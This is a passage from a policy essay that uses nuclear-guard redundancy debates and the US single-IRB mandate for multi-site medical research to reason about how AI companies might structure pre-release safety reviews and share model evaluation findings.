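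An AI reviewer may not provide this independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that AI models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model judging others favors those that resemble it. A company that uses one version of its model to check another should therefore be cautious about counting the result as a separate opinion.

### Can extra checks make a system less safe?

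After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Any new guard might be working for the terrorists. Guards might also work less hard because they expected others to do the job, which Sagan called social shirking. And people who felt safer might take more risks elsewhere.

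Downer illustrates harmful additions with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. Four engines are much less likely than two to all fail, but they are more likely to include one that explodes. His figures imply a 2.8% chance of disaster with two engines and 3.9% with four. In a release review, the equivalent of an exploding engine could be a reviewer who leaks the model's weights. An extra tester who needs only a restricted connection to the model adds much less risk than one who needs a copy of it.

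A reviewer who knows that nobody else will check catches half of dangerous models. If the same five reviewers shirk because they have colleagues, and each catches only 30%, together they still catch 83%. At 20% each, they catch 67%. Below about 13% each, the five catch fewer than the lone reviewer, because 0.87⁵ is about 0.5.

How much people relax as others are added is an empirical question, and Matthew Bunn (2004) shows in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's result depends heavily on his assumptions about it. In Sagan's model, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard. The force then became far more effective than Sagan's ever did, and although its effectiveness eventually declined, it never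 collapsed. Bunn found this version more plausible because so many facilities around the world use large numbers of guards.

The same change makes a large difference to reviewers who start at 50%. Five of them catch nothing under Sagan's subtraction and 78% under Bunn's multiplication, where the fifth adds only about one percentage point to what four catch.

Bunn also argued that extra people can make each other more effective. A larger force can follow a two-person rule, so nobody handles a critical task alone, and guards who expect to win are more likely to stay and fight. Similarly, a reviewer with a colleague who shares her doubts may find it easier to object to a launch that executives want. Bunn pointed out that Sagan had only warned about adding guards and had not recommended against it.

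*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later supported two of Sagan's three ideas with a simulation. In an earlier version of the work, infiltration could make security fall as guards were added, partly because the ability to supervise them did not grow. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration more damaging. Overconfidence did not cause a backfire by itself. Because the model was built on Sagan's own hypotheses, these results show that his argument is consistent, but not how often it applies.

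The strongest case for extra layers is that no single safeguard is good enough. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing. They also compared seven real AI safety techniques and tentatively concluded that many of their weaknesses are shared, though some techniques differed usefully from the rest.

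This answers Sagan only if the layers really differ, and that condition affects which reviewer a company should add. In the earlier example, four reviewers who share a test report miss 21.6% of dangerous models, and a fifth reader of the report lowers this to 20.6%. If the fifth reviewer is instead an outsider who runs her own tests, the figure falls to 17.3%. She is a much weaker reviewer than the others, catching only one dangerous model in five, but she can find what the report left out.

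Bunn wanted to settle the argument with data from mock attacks on nuclear sites. Hospitals and software teams have measured what second checks add, but an AI company could also test its own reviewers. It could plant a known problem in a draft report, see who noticed, and remove it before anyone made a decision. The company would not have to warn its reviewers, whereas the guards in Bunn's exercises knew when the attack was coming, for safety reasons.

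### How long five reviews take

Sah and Stiglitz left time out of their basic model, although they recognized that more levels of approval slow decisions. Suppose five reviews take ten days each on average, and their lengths vary at random, following an exponential distribution. In this common model of waiting times, most reviews finish sooner than average and a few take much longer. The five reviews take an average of 50 days if done one after another and 22.8 days if done in parallel.

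If every reviewer took exactly ten days, the parallel review would also take ten. The other 12.8 days of the 22.8-day average come from waiting for the slowest reviewer. On average, the first answer arrives after 2 days and the others follow at gaps of 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 days, so the company spends almost half the review waiting for one person.

Serial review does save some work, because once one reviewer refuses a model, the later ones don't have to review it. With the error rates used above, a dangerous model needs 1.9 reviews on average before someone refuses it. But a safe model needs 4.5, which takes about 45 days, so for most releases the company would save half a review and wait about 22 days longer than with parallel review.

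Objections make the review longer. Suppose five reviewers each independently pass a draft 80% of the time, and the company revises the draft after any objection. All five pass the same draft 32.8% of the time. If all five must review every new draft, the review takes 3.05 rounds on average. If only those who objected review the new draft, the average falls to 1.91 rounds.

The table converts this into days, assuming fixes take no time, a second look takes as long as the first, and a parallel round ends when everyone in it has answered. In the serial case, an objection stops the review at once.

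| Average length in days | No objections | Only objectors review again | Everyone reviews again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 50 | 62.5 | 102.6 |
| Parallel | 22.8 | 33.5 | 69.7 |

A company could lose the benefit of parallel review if every fix goes back to all the reviewers, because that is slower than a serial review that returns only to the reviewer who objected. Going back to the objector alone is safe only if the fix leaves the other reviewers' findings intact. New wording in the terms of use probably does, but more refusal training may not.

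A deadline limits the wait for the slowest reviewer, but its effect on errors depends heavily on how the company treats silence. If the company closes a single parallel round after 20 days, the average length falls from 22.8 days to 16.9, but in 52% of releases at least one reviewer will not have answered. Counting silence as approval raises the share of dangerous models that slip past the five independent reviewers from 3.1% to 5.9%. Counting it as refusal raises the share of safe models they block from 22.6% to 63%. The accountable decision-maker could avoid both rules by looking at which review is missing. A late answer about the terms of use might not justify waiting, while a late answer about biological weapons almost certainly would.

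## One ethics board instead of many: the US single-IRB mandate

US medical research has tried reducing the number of approvers. For decades, a study at twenty hospitals usually needed approval from twenty ethics committees, each reading the same plan. Between 2018 and 2020, the federal government began to require a single committee for most multi-site research it funds. Supporters expected faster reviews with no loss of safety, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on whether reviews became faster.

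### Twenty hospitals, twenty approvals

An institutional review board, or IRB, is a US committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. Congress required these boards for federally funded medical research in 1974, two years after a press report revealed that government researchers at Tuskegee had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Members check that researchers have kept the risks low and that volunteers will learn enough about the study to decide whether to take part. A board can ask for changes before approving a study.

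GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, counts about 2,300 boards, most of them at universities. Researchers traditionally used the board at their own institution, so a study at twenty hospitals went to twenty boards. Federal rules did not require this. A hospital could sign a reliance agreement, a contract in which one institution accepts another's review instead of doing its own and the two divide the remaining duties. But hospitals had reason to be careful, because between 1998 and 2002 federal officials suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities over IRB procedures, according to IFP, a think tank that campaigns for IRB reform. Universities responded by hiring full-time compliance staff.

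Each board could block a study only at its own hospital. Other hospitals could still go ahead, so one refusal did less damage than it would on a committee deciding whether to release an AI model. Requests for changes caused wider trouble, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, heard many complaints about them before it changed its policy. Researchers told NIH (2016) that different boards sometimes demanded different changes, so hospitals ended up running slightly different versions of the same study, which could skew the combined results. More often, the changes altered the style of the consent form or protected the hospital's legal interests. If the researchers adopted one board's change everywhere, the other boards had to review the plan again, much as a late safety fix can reopen the security review of an AI model.

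Some studies needed approval from dozens of boards. *Conducting research using the emergency exception from informed consent* describes a trial in the US and Canada on patients too ill to give consent. The trial's 24 main sites needed approval from 101 boards. The median time from submission to approval was 108 days, and each board asked for between zero and seven revisions. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, researchers submitted two study plans to a total of 34 boards at universities and state medical associations. The boards took between 0 and 130 days to reach a final vote, and none objected to either study.

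Separate boards were not always slow, though. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes a 14-site study in which boards approved applications an average of 14 days after submission. The sites had taken 45 days to submit them.

A study at 48 Veterans Affairs facilities cut its median approval time from 255 days to 94, mainly by hiring an experienced IRB coordinator. According to *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial*, most of the wait came from research committees that had to approve the study before the ethics board would review it. The ethics boards took only two to four weeks.

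### How researchers worked around slow boards

Researchers facing a slow board can choose another, change the study or give up. There is testimony about all three.

In Canada, a contributor to Healthy Debate's *How do patients feel about research ethics review* (2025) said that anyone who has worked on a multi-site study has discussed which board to approach first for the fastest approval. Choosing a board this way is legal and perhaps sensible, but it rewards boards for speed whether or not they are careful. In the US, some commenters on NIH's policy warned that multiple reviews made researchers reluctant to join rigorous multi-site studies and encouraged smaller, simpler designs. That would be a serious problem, because a small study can easily miss a rare side effect.

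Researchers interviewed for *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines* described losing studies because of delays in ethics review. One hospital withdrew from an international trial because approval arrived when the trial was about to close. The head of a research firm counted at least three recent cases in which potential foreign partners had backed out because review took too long.

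Institutions have also bypassed their own boards. In 1998 four New York medical centers founded an independent IRB called BRANY because, IFP reports, their own boards and research offices were often too slow to attract drug companies' trials. Independent boards charge fees and are not part of a hospital or university. The share of US investigational drug research they reviewed rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, according to GAO.

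University researchers rarely have that choice. IFP describes a study of stored tissue samples that waited two and a half years for approval, though such low-risk work normally needs only a light review. The university made the researchers use its own "IRB writer", who took six months to produce a first draft. An independent board later estimated that it could have handled the study in about seven days for $1,105. The case comes from an anonymous interview in a paper arguing for reform, so we can't infer from it how common such delays are.

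Most of this evidence is anecdotal. The most important part is the hardest to collect, since nobody records the studies that researchers made smaller or never proposed because they dreaded the approvals.

### From one cancer board to a federal requirement

NIH's National Cancer Institute set up a central board in 2001 for its large late-stage treatment trials. *Ten years of Central IRB review* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026) traces how NIH's networks for neurological and stroke trials later copied the idea. In 2010 Wagner and colleagues published an evaluation of the cancer board's costs and benefits, which NIH cited as evidence that a single board was more cost-effective.

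The evaluation was a weak basis for a national rule. SACHRP, a committee that advises the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), pointed out in its *Recommendations Regarding the Draft NIH Policy* (2015) that the evaluation was the only paper NIH had cited on cost. The evaluation also concerned a permanent national board with its own staff, whereas NIH was proposing that any hospital's board might review for the others. Most hospitals had neither the software nor the procedures to do this. The committee added that even the cancer board caused delays by repeatedly asking researchers to reformat documents, fix hyperlinks and change margins.

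In 2011, HHS proposed changes to the Common Rule, the research protections that federal agencies share, and raised the idea of using one board for all of a study's US sites. It wanted to reduce "burden, delay and ambiguity for investigators". NIH published a draft policy in December 2014 and received 167 comments. Individual researchers, scientific societies and patient groups mostly approved. Universities and their boards often shared the aim but disliked the requirement, and asked NIH to offer extra money to studies that chose a single board.

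They objected mainly that a distant board would not know local conditions. State laws differ on matters such as the age of consent, and a local board may know that a particular researcher is careless or that a nearby community has reason to distrust the hospital. Universities also predicted that negotiating agreements would take time, and that they might have to deal with hundreds of lead boards. SACHRP argued that IRBs added only modest delay, if any, to the start of a study, so a mandate would disrupt the system for little gain. It wanted NIH to collect data first.

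NIH went ahead with the policy in June 2016 without narrowing its basic scope. It allowed exceptions where federal, state or tribal rules forbade a single board, and for other compelling reasons. A hospital could still repeat the review, but not with NIH's money. NIH first set the start date for May 2017, then moved it to January 2018. In 2020 the revised Common Rule extended the requirement to other federally supported research involving more than one institution. That October, HHS allowed an exception during the COVID-19 pandemic, too late for the large US treatment trials that had already arranged single-board review.

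The requirement still doesn't cover trials that companies pay for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates them, proposed a similar rule in September 2022, and Linke and colleagues still described it as a proposal in January 2026. This gap matters less because drug companies often use one independent board for all their sites anyway.

### Did approval get faster?

The results are mixed, and the studies measure different things.

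The most favorable figures come from INVESTED, an NIH-funded trial of two flu vaccines. IFP reports that hospitals that handed over their ethics review got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days for those that did not. But some hospitals that handed it over still repeated parts of the review, and they reported higher initial costs and more administrative work because the process was unfamiliar.

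*A comparison of institutional review board models and study efficiency* (Kohlmann, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 110 US sites in one observational study of children's health. Each site had chosen either a single board or its local one. Median approval took 19 days with the single board and 20 with local boards. Sites with slow local boards may have been more inclined to choose the single board, so the comparison can't show how approval times would have changed if every site had used it. The median wait from receiving the study documents to enrolling the first participant was 191 days with the single board and 243 with local boards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Review took only about three weeks of that wait.

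A single board can be slow to approve the first site, so it saves time only if enough sites share it. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* (Hunter, Willson and colleagues, 2024) follows a small company testing a monitoring device at four children's hospitals. The board of record, whose decision counts for every hospital that relies on it, took 42 weeks to approve the first hospital (11 months elsewhere in the paper) and about a month to approve each later one. That averages 13.5 weeks per hospital. At the same pace, twenty hospitals would average about six weeks each, though all of them would have to wait for the first approval.

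These numbers come from one company and four hospitals, partly during the pandemic, so they may not apply elsewhere. The hospitals also did their own IRB processing, which took an average of 14 weeks. Negotiating the contracts took longer than ethics review, with an average of 41 weeks, and negotiating the budgets took an average of 36.

In Europe, central review was slower. Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020), in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, examined approvals for CENTER-TBI, an observational study of brain injuries at 66 hospitals in 18 countries. Every country reviewed the same study plan under its own rules. The table gives the median time from submission until a hospital had every ethics approval it needed to start.

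| Arrangement | Countries | Hospitals with data | Median days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local review only | 7 | 10 | 50 |
| Central approval valid nationwide | 5 | 16 | 98 |
| Central approval, then a limited local check | 2 | 15 | 104 |
| Central approval, then a full local review | 4 | 17 | 189 |

The central arrangements had a combined median of 138 days. This does not prove that centralizing review slows it down, because the countries that reviewed locally (Spain, Serbia and Latvia) differ in many other ways from those that reviewed centrally (France, Germany and the UK). Central boards also asked for more rounds of revision. The difference between the last two rows is easier to explain. A local check of whether the hospital could carry out the study added little to the typical time, but countries where local boards repeated the whole ethics review took almost twice as long as those with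 one nationwide approval. An AI company that appointed a lead safety reviewer and then let every department redo the assessment would be copying the slowest of the four arrangements.

American hospitals also often add local reviews to the single board's review. *ACTIV trials*, an account of the large US COVID-19 treatment trials, describes many sites doing this even though the rules required a single board. In *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study*, 85 sites received approval from one board of record, but 40% of the submissions still involved local review. Approval took longest at sites that used SMART IRB, a standard reliance agreement designed to save time. Those sites may have been slower for other reasons, but the agreement did not guarantee quick approval.

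Hospitals need time to hand a study's review over to an outside board. Mount Sinai's *Q3 July to September 2025 Quarterly Report* (2025) gives a median of 60 days for a full local review at the New York hospital. When researchers asked to use an outside board, the hospital took a median of 31 days to confirm the arrangement and 70 to finish processing the request. The two groups of studies probably differed, so the figures don't show that relying on another board is slower. But when processing these requests takes ten weeks, much of the delay that the mandate was supposed to remove is still there.

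The longest recent figure, 216 days, is also the easiest to misread, because it includes more than the board's review time. It comes from *Analysis of time to regulatory approval in an exception from informed consent* (Stephens, Carroll-Ledbetter and colleagues, 2025), which studied 62 US trauma centers in a trial on patients too badly injured to consent. One central board reviewed all the centers, and the median time from a center's kickoff call to the board's approval was 216 days. During that time, each center had to consult its local community through online meetings and a social media campaign of at least two months. The median center took 79 days to start the campaign. Starting and running the campaign therefore took roughly 140 of the 216 days, before the board had the center's report to read. Stephens and colleagues blamed local administration for much of the delay and called for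 hospitals to harmonize their procedures.

Faster ethics review lets a site start sooner only if that review is the last thing the site is waiting for. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance During the Start-up* examined this in nine large heart trials. About half the sites signed their contract first, then waited a median of 30 more days for regulatory approval. The others had approval first and waited a median of 46 days for the contract. A faster board could therefore have led to an earlier start at only about half the sites. An AI company could check its own launches the same way by recording which sign-off arrived last and how long after the others it came.

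### What one board costs

It is hard to tell whether the mandate saved money. Universities usually pay for their boards out of the general overhead they charge on federal grants, so nobody knows what a local review of a federally funded study used to cost. Under the new policy, researchers can charge the added cost of a single board directly to the grant. Because that makes visible a cost that had been hidden in overhead, the new system could look more expensive even if the total fell.

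Hospitals that rely on another board still have expenses, because they check their researchers' qualifications and conflicts of interest, among other duties, and correspond with the lead board. SACHRP warned in 2015 that savings in one place might create substantial costs in another, and wanted NIH to pay for the local work as well as the central review. The lead board takes on much more work. The University of Cincinnati, whose board oversees most trials in NIH's stroke network, needed a dedicated liaison officer, paid for by the network's grant. In 2020 the network added an independent board because the university could not easily hire staff fast enough to keep up.

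IFP compared the posted fees that 44 research universities and three independent boards charge companies. Both groups charged similar amounts for an initial review, though the independent boards charged more for continuing oversight. This rough comparison suggests that outside review isn't inherently expensive, but a hospital that keeps paying for its own board still spends more if it also buys an outside review at market price.

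### Pearce and Tsan on whether the delays are over

In 2026 two researchers disagreed about whether the mandate had solved the problem. Joshua Pearce, who works on engineering leadership and innovation at Western University in Canada, argued in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026) that slow ethics approval causes far more deaths than it prevents. He wanted IRBs to inform terminally ill patients about risky trials and let the patients decide whether to join. Min-Fu Tsan defended the boards in a reply. By Pearce's account, Tsan argued that Pearce had no data showing that IRB review delays trials, and that the single-board rule had eliminated the delays caused by multiple boards.

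Pearce answered in July with *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (2026). He objected that the mandate's existence does not prove that it works, and that it leaves out company-funded trials, single-site studies and research abroad. He also cited a 2023 paper by Green and colleagues, which found that the policy had often "shifted or even increased burden rather than reduced it".

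Pearce has the stronger argument about the mandate, since hospitals still add their own reviews and Kohlmann and colleagues found no significant gain in speed. But some of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. He presents the 216 days at the trauma centers as proof that IRB delays continue, although public consultation took up much of that time. He also cites a stroke trial in which sites took a median of 784 days to open, but that period starts at the first submission to a regulator and includes far more than ethics review.

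His best example is the Real-Time IRB, a project that cut review time from 63 days to 18.8 by changing how the review was done, not by reducing the number of boards. The larger claim, that ethics boards cause more deaths than they prevent, needs evidence about what the boards prevent as well as what they delay. Nobody has good figures for the harm that IRBs prevent, and many of the figures in Pearce's original article are about drug regulators rather than IRBs.

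### Nobody has measured the protection

GAO reported in January 2023 that the two federal agencies overseeing IRBs, the FDA and HHS's Office for Human Research Protections, had not assessed how well the boards protect people or worked out how to do so. Researchers have no validated measure of a board's effectiveness, and a board is only one of several safeguards, so a study may avoid injuries because of a careful doctor rather than its board. GAO recommended that the agencies bring experts together to find a method, and HHS agreed.

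Inspections don't fill the gap, because they are rare and check only whether boards follow the rules. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and the HHS office aimed for three or four routine ones a year. Even if every inspection had covered a different board, inspectors would have reached only about 6% of the 2,300 boards in a year.

This makes it impossible to say whether replacing twenty boards with one has made research more or less safe. No board rejected CENTER-TBI, and none of the 34 boards that received the two test plans rejected them, though some boards asked for changes to consent forms or questioned blood sampling and data security. But CENTER-TBI mostly observed patients already receiving treatment, so its approval is weak evidence of what a second board might catch in a risky drug trial.

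Twenty boards reading the same plan could all miss a danger that it left out, just as reviewers who share one test report could. A single board has a different weakness, because any flaw it overlooks goes through at every site. That risk grows if a few companies do most of the reviewing, and mergers, partly financed by private equity, have been reducing the number of independent boards. Some policymakers worry that boards paid by the studies they review may put revenue ahead of scrutiny. IFP replies that university boards also have conflicts of interest, because their employers depend on the grants.

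In the one direct test, GAO investigators invented a medical device, wrote a fake study of it and sent the plan to three independent boards. In 2009 they reported that one board, which later closed, had approved it. Three boards are far too few to give a failure rate, and the investigators didn't send the plan to university boards for comparison. Repeating the test with more boards of both kinds would show how often each kind notices a flaw and how much a second review adds.

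## Relying on another institution's review: what reliance agreements divide

Under a reliance agreement, a hospital lets another institution's board decide whether to approve a study but keeps many other duties. The most widely used agreement is SMART IRB, which launched in 2016 with NIH funding. Hospitals often had to negotiate a new contract for each study, with lawyers on both sides. Now they can sign once and reuse the same terms. More than 1,270 institutions had signed by the time of Harvard Catalyst's *Streamlining Human Research Protections*, an interview with Nichelle Cobb, who helped develop the agreement. She knew of nobody collecting systematic data on whether single-board review saves time or money.

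### How a hospital hands over its review

Cobb, Witte and colleagues (2019), in *The SMART IRB platform*, call the agreement a treaty among its members. The original text, SMART IRB's *Master Common Reciprocal Institutional Review Board Authorization Agreement* (2016), set a few conditions for joining. A hospital must have given the federal government a formal assurance that it protects research subjects, and must name a contact person. If it has its own board, it must also have assessed the quality of its protections within the past five years, or begun to. This condition is meant to build trust between institutions that may have to accept each other's reviews, but it is fairly weak because a self-assessment can satisfy it.

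Joining the agreement doesn't commit a hospital to any study. For each study, the lead researcher asks her own institution whether a shared review is appropriate. If it says yes, it gets the first chance to be the reviewer of record, unless a funder or regulator requires a different board. If it declines that role, the participating institutions choose another reviewer. A hospital that dislikes the choice can stay out, but it can't stop the others from going ahead.

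The hospitals that agree then cede review, meaning the chosen board decides for them throughout the study. A hospital can take a study back immediately, though its funder may not let it continue. Researchers confuse ceding review with approving the study. In *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)*, Serdoz, Edwards and colleagues (2022) had heard of some who started work once their local office had finished its part, unaware that they still needed the board's approval, and of others who went straight to the board without telling their local office.

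The board also needs information about each hospital. IREx, a web platform developed at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, collects it in two parts. The hospital fills in a profile once, with facts that rarely change, such as the age of consent in its state. For each study, it then answers questions on topics such as staff qualifications and conflicts of interest. Hospitals typically accepted the terms of reliance within two days of opening a study on IREx. But in 2020, the median wait between the lead site's approval and another hospital's application to the board was 108 days. Local offices documented their reviews in a median of 17 days, so Serdoz and colleagues suspected that more of the delay came from researchers working out local procedures.

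If something goes wrong during the study, the hospital has to tell the board. The board normally drafts any report to federal agencies and gives the hospital at least five business days to comment. The board doesn't have to accept the comments, but the hospital can send its own report.

The table shows the usual division of duties, based on SMART IRB's *Institution v. IRB Responsibilities* (2018) and the defaults in its *Implementation Checklist and Documentation Tool* (2025).

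| Duty | Reviewer of record | Relying institution |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the study | Decides | Must not repeat the review, but may check its quality and comment |
| Local laws and policies | Takes them into account | Identifies and reports them |
| Conflicts of interest | May impose stricter conditions | Examines its own researchers and proposes how to manage conflicts |
| Training and qualifications | May ask for evidence | Checks its own researchers |
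| Radiation, pharmacy, nursing and biosafety | Considers findings that affect the study's risks | Carries out the checks |
| Use of private health information | Decides only if the parties choose this | Decides by default, or names a third party |
| Investigations that the board starts | Conducts them by default | Cooperates, and may run its own audits |
| Reports to federal agencies | Drafts and sends them by default | May comment and send its own |
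| Discipline of a researcher | Can act only on the study | Decides |

Some of these defaults have changed. In 2019 the reviewer of record normally made the privacy decisions, but by 2025 those decisions had gone back to the relying institution. Hospitals have begun using version 3.0 of the agreement, but University of Washington's *For the Record* (2025) notes that arrangements made under earlier versions can stay as they are. Two studies at the same hospital may therefore divide the work differently, so a written record is important, and HHS (2025) requires one for research under the Common Rule.

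Misconduct is one of the hardest matters to divide. Suppose a researcher repeatedly enrolls patients who don't qualify for a trial. The outside board can stop the trial at her hospital, but only the hospital can discipline her, and it may have to rely on the board's findings without seeing all the evidence. Boards also disagree about which breaches are serious, so the same mistake can have very different consequences under different boards. This division of powers is reasonable, since the board doesn't employ the researcher, but it works only if both sides use the same definitions and share what they know.

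### Why local review survived

*Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) explains why hospitals still examine studies after handing the ethics review to another institution. Under federal rules, a hospital remains responsible for the people in its studies. It has to know which studies are under way, whether the researchers are competent and whether it has enough nurses and equipment. Separate committees may also have to approve the use of radiation or biological materials. Many hospitals use their ethics review software for all of this, so a researcher who needs only a radiation check may have to enter the whole study.

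These reasons justify some local checks, but some hospitals also reassess whether the study meets the federal criteria for approval, which they had agreed to let the outside board decide. An official interviewed for *Stakeholder Reflections on Implementing the National Institutes of Health's Policy* (Corneli, McKenna and colleagues, 2023) said that researchers at the official's institution sometimes get the outside board's approval before a local clinical unit reviews the study, and that the unit's reviewers then "invariably want changes that can't be made".

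Green and colleagues reported on a half-day video workshop held in March 2022. The organizers invited 63 people from 47 organizations, and 14 members of the SMART IRB team also took part. Three of the report's five authors had also helped write Cobb's account of the agreement. People who run these offices are a good source on why duplicate review persists, but nobody at the workshop measured how common it is, so the report's claim that most relying institutions still require an internal submission is an informed impression. In his dispute with Tsan, Pearce cited Green and colleagues as evidence that the mandate had often increased the burden, but a workshop can't establish that.

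Reliance could cover some of the other committees too. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* describes an agreement that lets institutions accept each other's biosafety reviews. Duplicate reviews fell, and the organizers believed researchers had less work, though they found this hard to measure.

### When nobody wants the job, or somebody takes it back

Even when an agreement divides the work clearly, there may be no one willing to do it. Hu, Holl and Raval (2022), in *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate*, describe a trial they launched at 18 children's hospitals in 2019. None of the hospitals, including the lead researcher's own, would serve as reviewer of record. Commercial boards gave estimates of $85,000 to $140,000. After the researchers hired one, many of the hospitals still insisted on reviewing the study themselves. Negotiations over the wording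 of consent forms and the use of electronic consent took a long time, and approval came months late.

The rules required a single board but didn't require any particular board to accept the work. An AI company that wants several parties to rely on one tester could run into the same problem if it waits until the model is ready before finding a tester and agreeing on the fee.

A second trial had a willing reviewer, the University of Pittsburgh's board, but one institution's own board required a modification after the institution had ceded its review. White, Proulx and colleagues (2021), in *Recruiting underrepresented individuals in a double pandemic*, report that this delayed recruitment there by seven weeks. The trial compared ways of supporting early-career researchers, mainly through mentoring, coursework and networking, so it is hard to imagine a danger that justified the delay. In effect,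 the local board used a serial veto that it had already agreed to give up. The delay affected only one of the 26 institutions, but if an AI company releases the same version of a model everywhere, a late change for one customer could hold up all the others.

Pittsburgh found a simple way to reduce other delays. Institutions kept returning forms with errors that needed corrections and new signatures, so the university began sending out forms with the standard information already filled in.

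Lidz and colleagues (2018) interviewed 102 people at 20 boards that reviewed studies for other institutions, and almost all of them found reliance agreements complex. The time and effort needed to draw them up was perhaps the biggest obstacle to faster review. SMART IRB's standard agreement removes much of that work, but some institutions add their own terms. For instance, the agreement doesn't require institutions to cover each other's legal losses, but Johns Hopkins Medicine asks for a separate letter on this in its *Execution of Reliance Agreements For Studies Subject to Single IRB Review*. If the two institutions later swap roles, they may need a second letter.

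### What a distant board needs to know

Hospitals often defend local review by pointing to "local context", but the term is vague. Morain, Bollinger and colleagues tried to define it in *Local context review by single institutional review boards* (2024). They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see the group's earlier answers before each new round. Twenty-one experts took part in the first round and 20 in the second.

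Most of the 20 panelists agreed that a board should consider the people likely to join the study, the researchers, the institution, and state and local law. They agreed less on the purpose of doing so. Ten thought that complying with laws and policies mattered most, and nine chose protecting local participants. Sixteen thought that current procedures dealt adequately with state and local laws, but only nine said the same about the characteristics of participants. This is a small panel's opinion, but the pattern is plausible, because a hospital can copy a state's age of consent into a form much more easily than it can summarize a community's reasons for distrusting doctors.

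Some important local facts don't appear on the usual forms. Johnson, Singleton and colleagues (2022), in *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review in the Trial Innovation Network*, describe several studies that compared a new treatment with usual care. The network's boards found that usual care often differed between hospitals. A risky new treatment may be worth trying where the existing one is poor, but not where it is good, so the boards had to weigh risks and benefits separately for different hospitals. They often learned about these differences by chance, while talking to hospital staff, and later began adding study-specific questions.

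### Which AI findings could another party accept?

All the hospitals in a trial usually follow the same plan, but AI laboratories mostly release different models, so a laboratory can't use tests of a rival's model as evidence that its own is safe. Relying on another institution's review makes more sense when several organizations handle the same model, as when a second laboratory builds a product on it, a cloud company hosts it or a government agency uses it.

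| Finding about the model | Could another party accept it? | What the other party would still need to check |
|---|---|---|
| It can perform a dangerous task | Yes, for the same snapshot | Whether its own tools would let the model do more |
| Testers found no serious jailbreak | Only if it knows their methods, hours and access | Whether its own product opens new routes of attack |
| It refuses most harmful requests | Only with the same filters and standing instructions | Any filter or instruction that it changes |
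| It resists prompt injection | In part | The documents, websites and systems that the model will use |
| Its weights are secure | No | Its own servers and staff |
| Its release is lawful | No | The law and contracts where people will use it |

Evidence that a model is dangerous is easier to share than evidence that it is safe. If one competent tester shows that a model can write a working cyberattack, a second tester learns little by repeating the demonstration. But if the first tester fails to get an attack out of the model, the result depends on how hard she tried and what tools she had, so a relying institution needs her methods as well as her conclusion.

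Further training can weaken refusals or add abilities. If the second laboratory trains the model further, it could use the original findings to decide what to test, but it should run the refusal tests again on the new version. A cloud host that runs the model unchanged could accept the biology and cybersecurity results, but not the developer's sign-off on security, because every additional copy of the weights is another one that could be stolen.

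A government agency could rely on the same results for general capabilities but would need to test the model's behavior on its own networks, perhaps using classified information. The American and British testers could also split the work by running different tests on the same snapshot, instead of taking turns, as the White House briefly wanted in September. They would first have to trust each other's methods and agree on what they could disclose.

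Where a model is used also affects whether a known risk is acceptable, much as usual care did in the hospital trials. A model that finds software flaws may be very useful to a bank's security team, which can repair the bank's systems, but much more dangerous in a product open to anyone. Reviewers for the bank and for the public product could rely on the same measurement of the model's skill and reasonably reach opposite decisions.

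A hospital's reviewer of record usually doesn't sell the treatment, but many AI customers, such as cloud hosts and agencies, may have only the developer's own tests to rely on. The developer loses money if those tests show that the model is unsafe. An outside tester with full access would be a better reviewer of record, but developers have often allowed only short testing periods, which would limit how much anyone could rely on the results.

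The parties would also have to report problems to each other after release. A tester can withdraw her sign-off if she finds a new flaw, but only the host can cut off a customer who is misusing the model or discipline an employee who turned off a filter. An interviewee in the study by Corneli and colleagues described discovering that a hospital was using an outdated study plan because the reviewing institution hadn't sent the new one in time. A cloud host could similarly keep running a vulnerable version of a model after the developer has fixed it.

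### When the only reviewer is wrong

The strongest reason against reliance is that one reviewer's mistake reaches everyone who relies on that review. An official interviewed by Corneli and colleagues said that when 14 boards review a study, one sometimes notices a missing risk and its warning spreads to the other sites. With a single board, the official said, "Less eyes can mean less opportunities to catch something."

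Relying on a single board could greatly reduce the chance of noticing an obscure risk. If each of the 14 boards had a 5% chance of noticing it and judged independently, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 51%.

The usual reply is that reviewers may leave the work to each other, like the guards in Sagan's warning. Jerry Menikoff argued in a 2010 editorial that multiple reviews spread responsibility so widely that they may expose volunteers to undue risks, according to *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* (Hahn, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019). He may well be right that spreading responsibility weakens review. But in the example, the single board would have to become ten times as likely to notice the risk to match the other arrangement, and clearer responsibility alone probably wouldn't achieve that.

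A better reply is that the 14 boards all read the same study plan, so the extra boards probably add much less than the example suggests. But a shared mistake could do more harm in AI. A trial enrolls patients over months or years, so researchers have time to notice a problem, whereas a faulty test result could lead several cloud companies to offer a dangerous model to millions of people on the same day.

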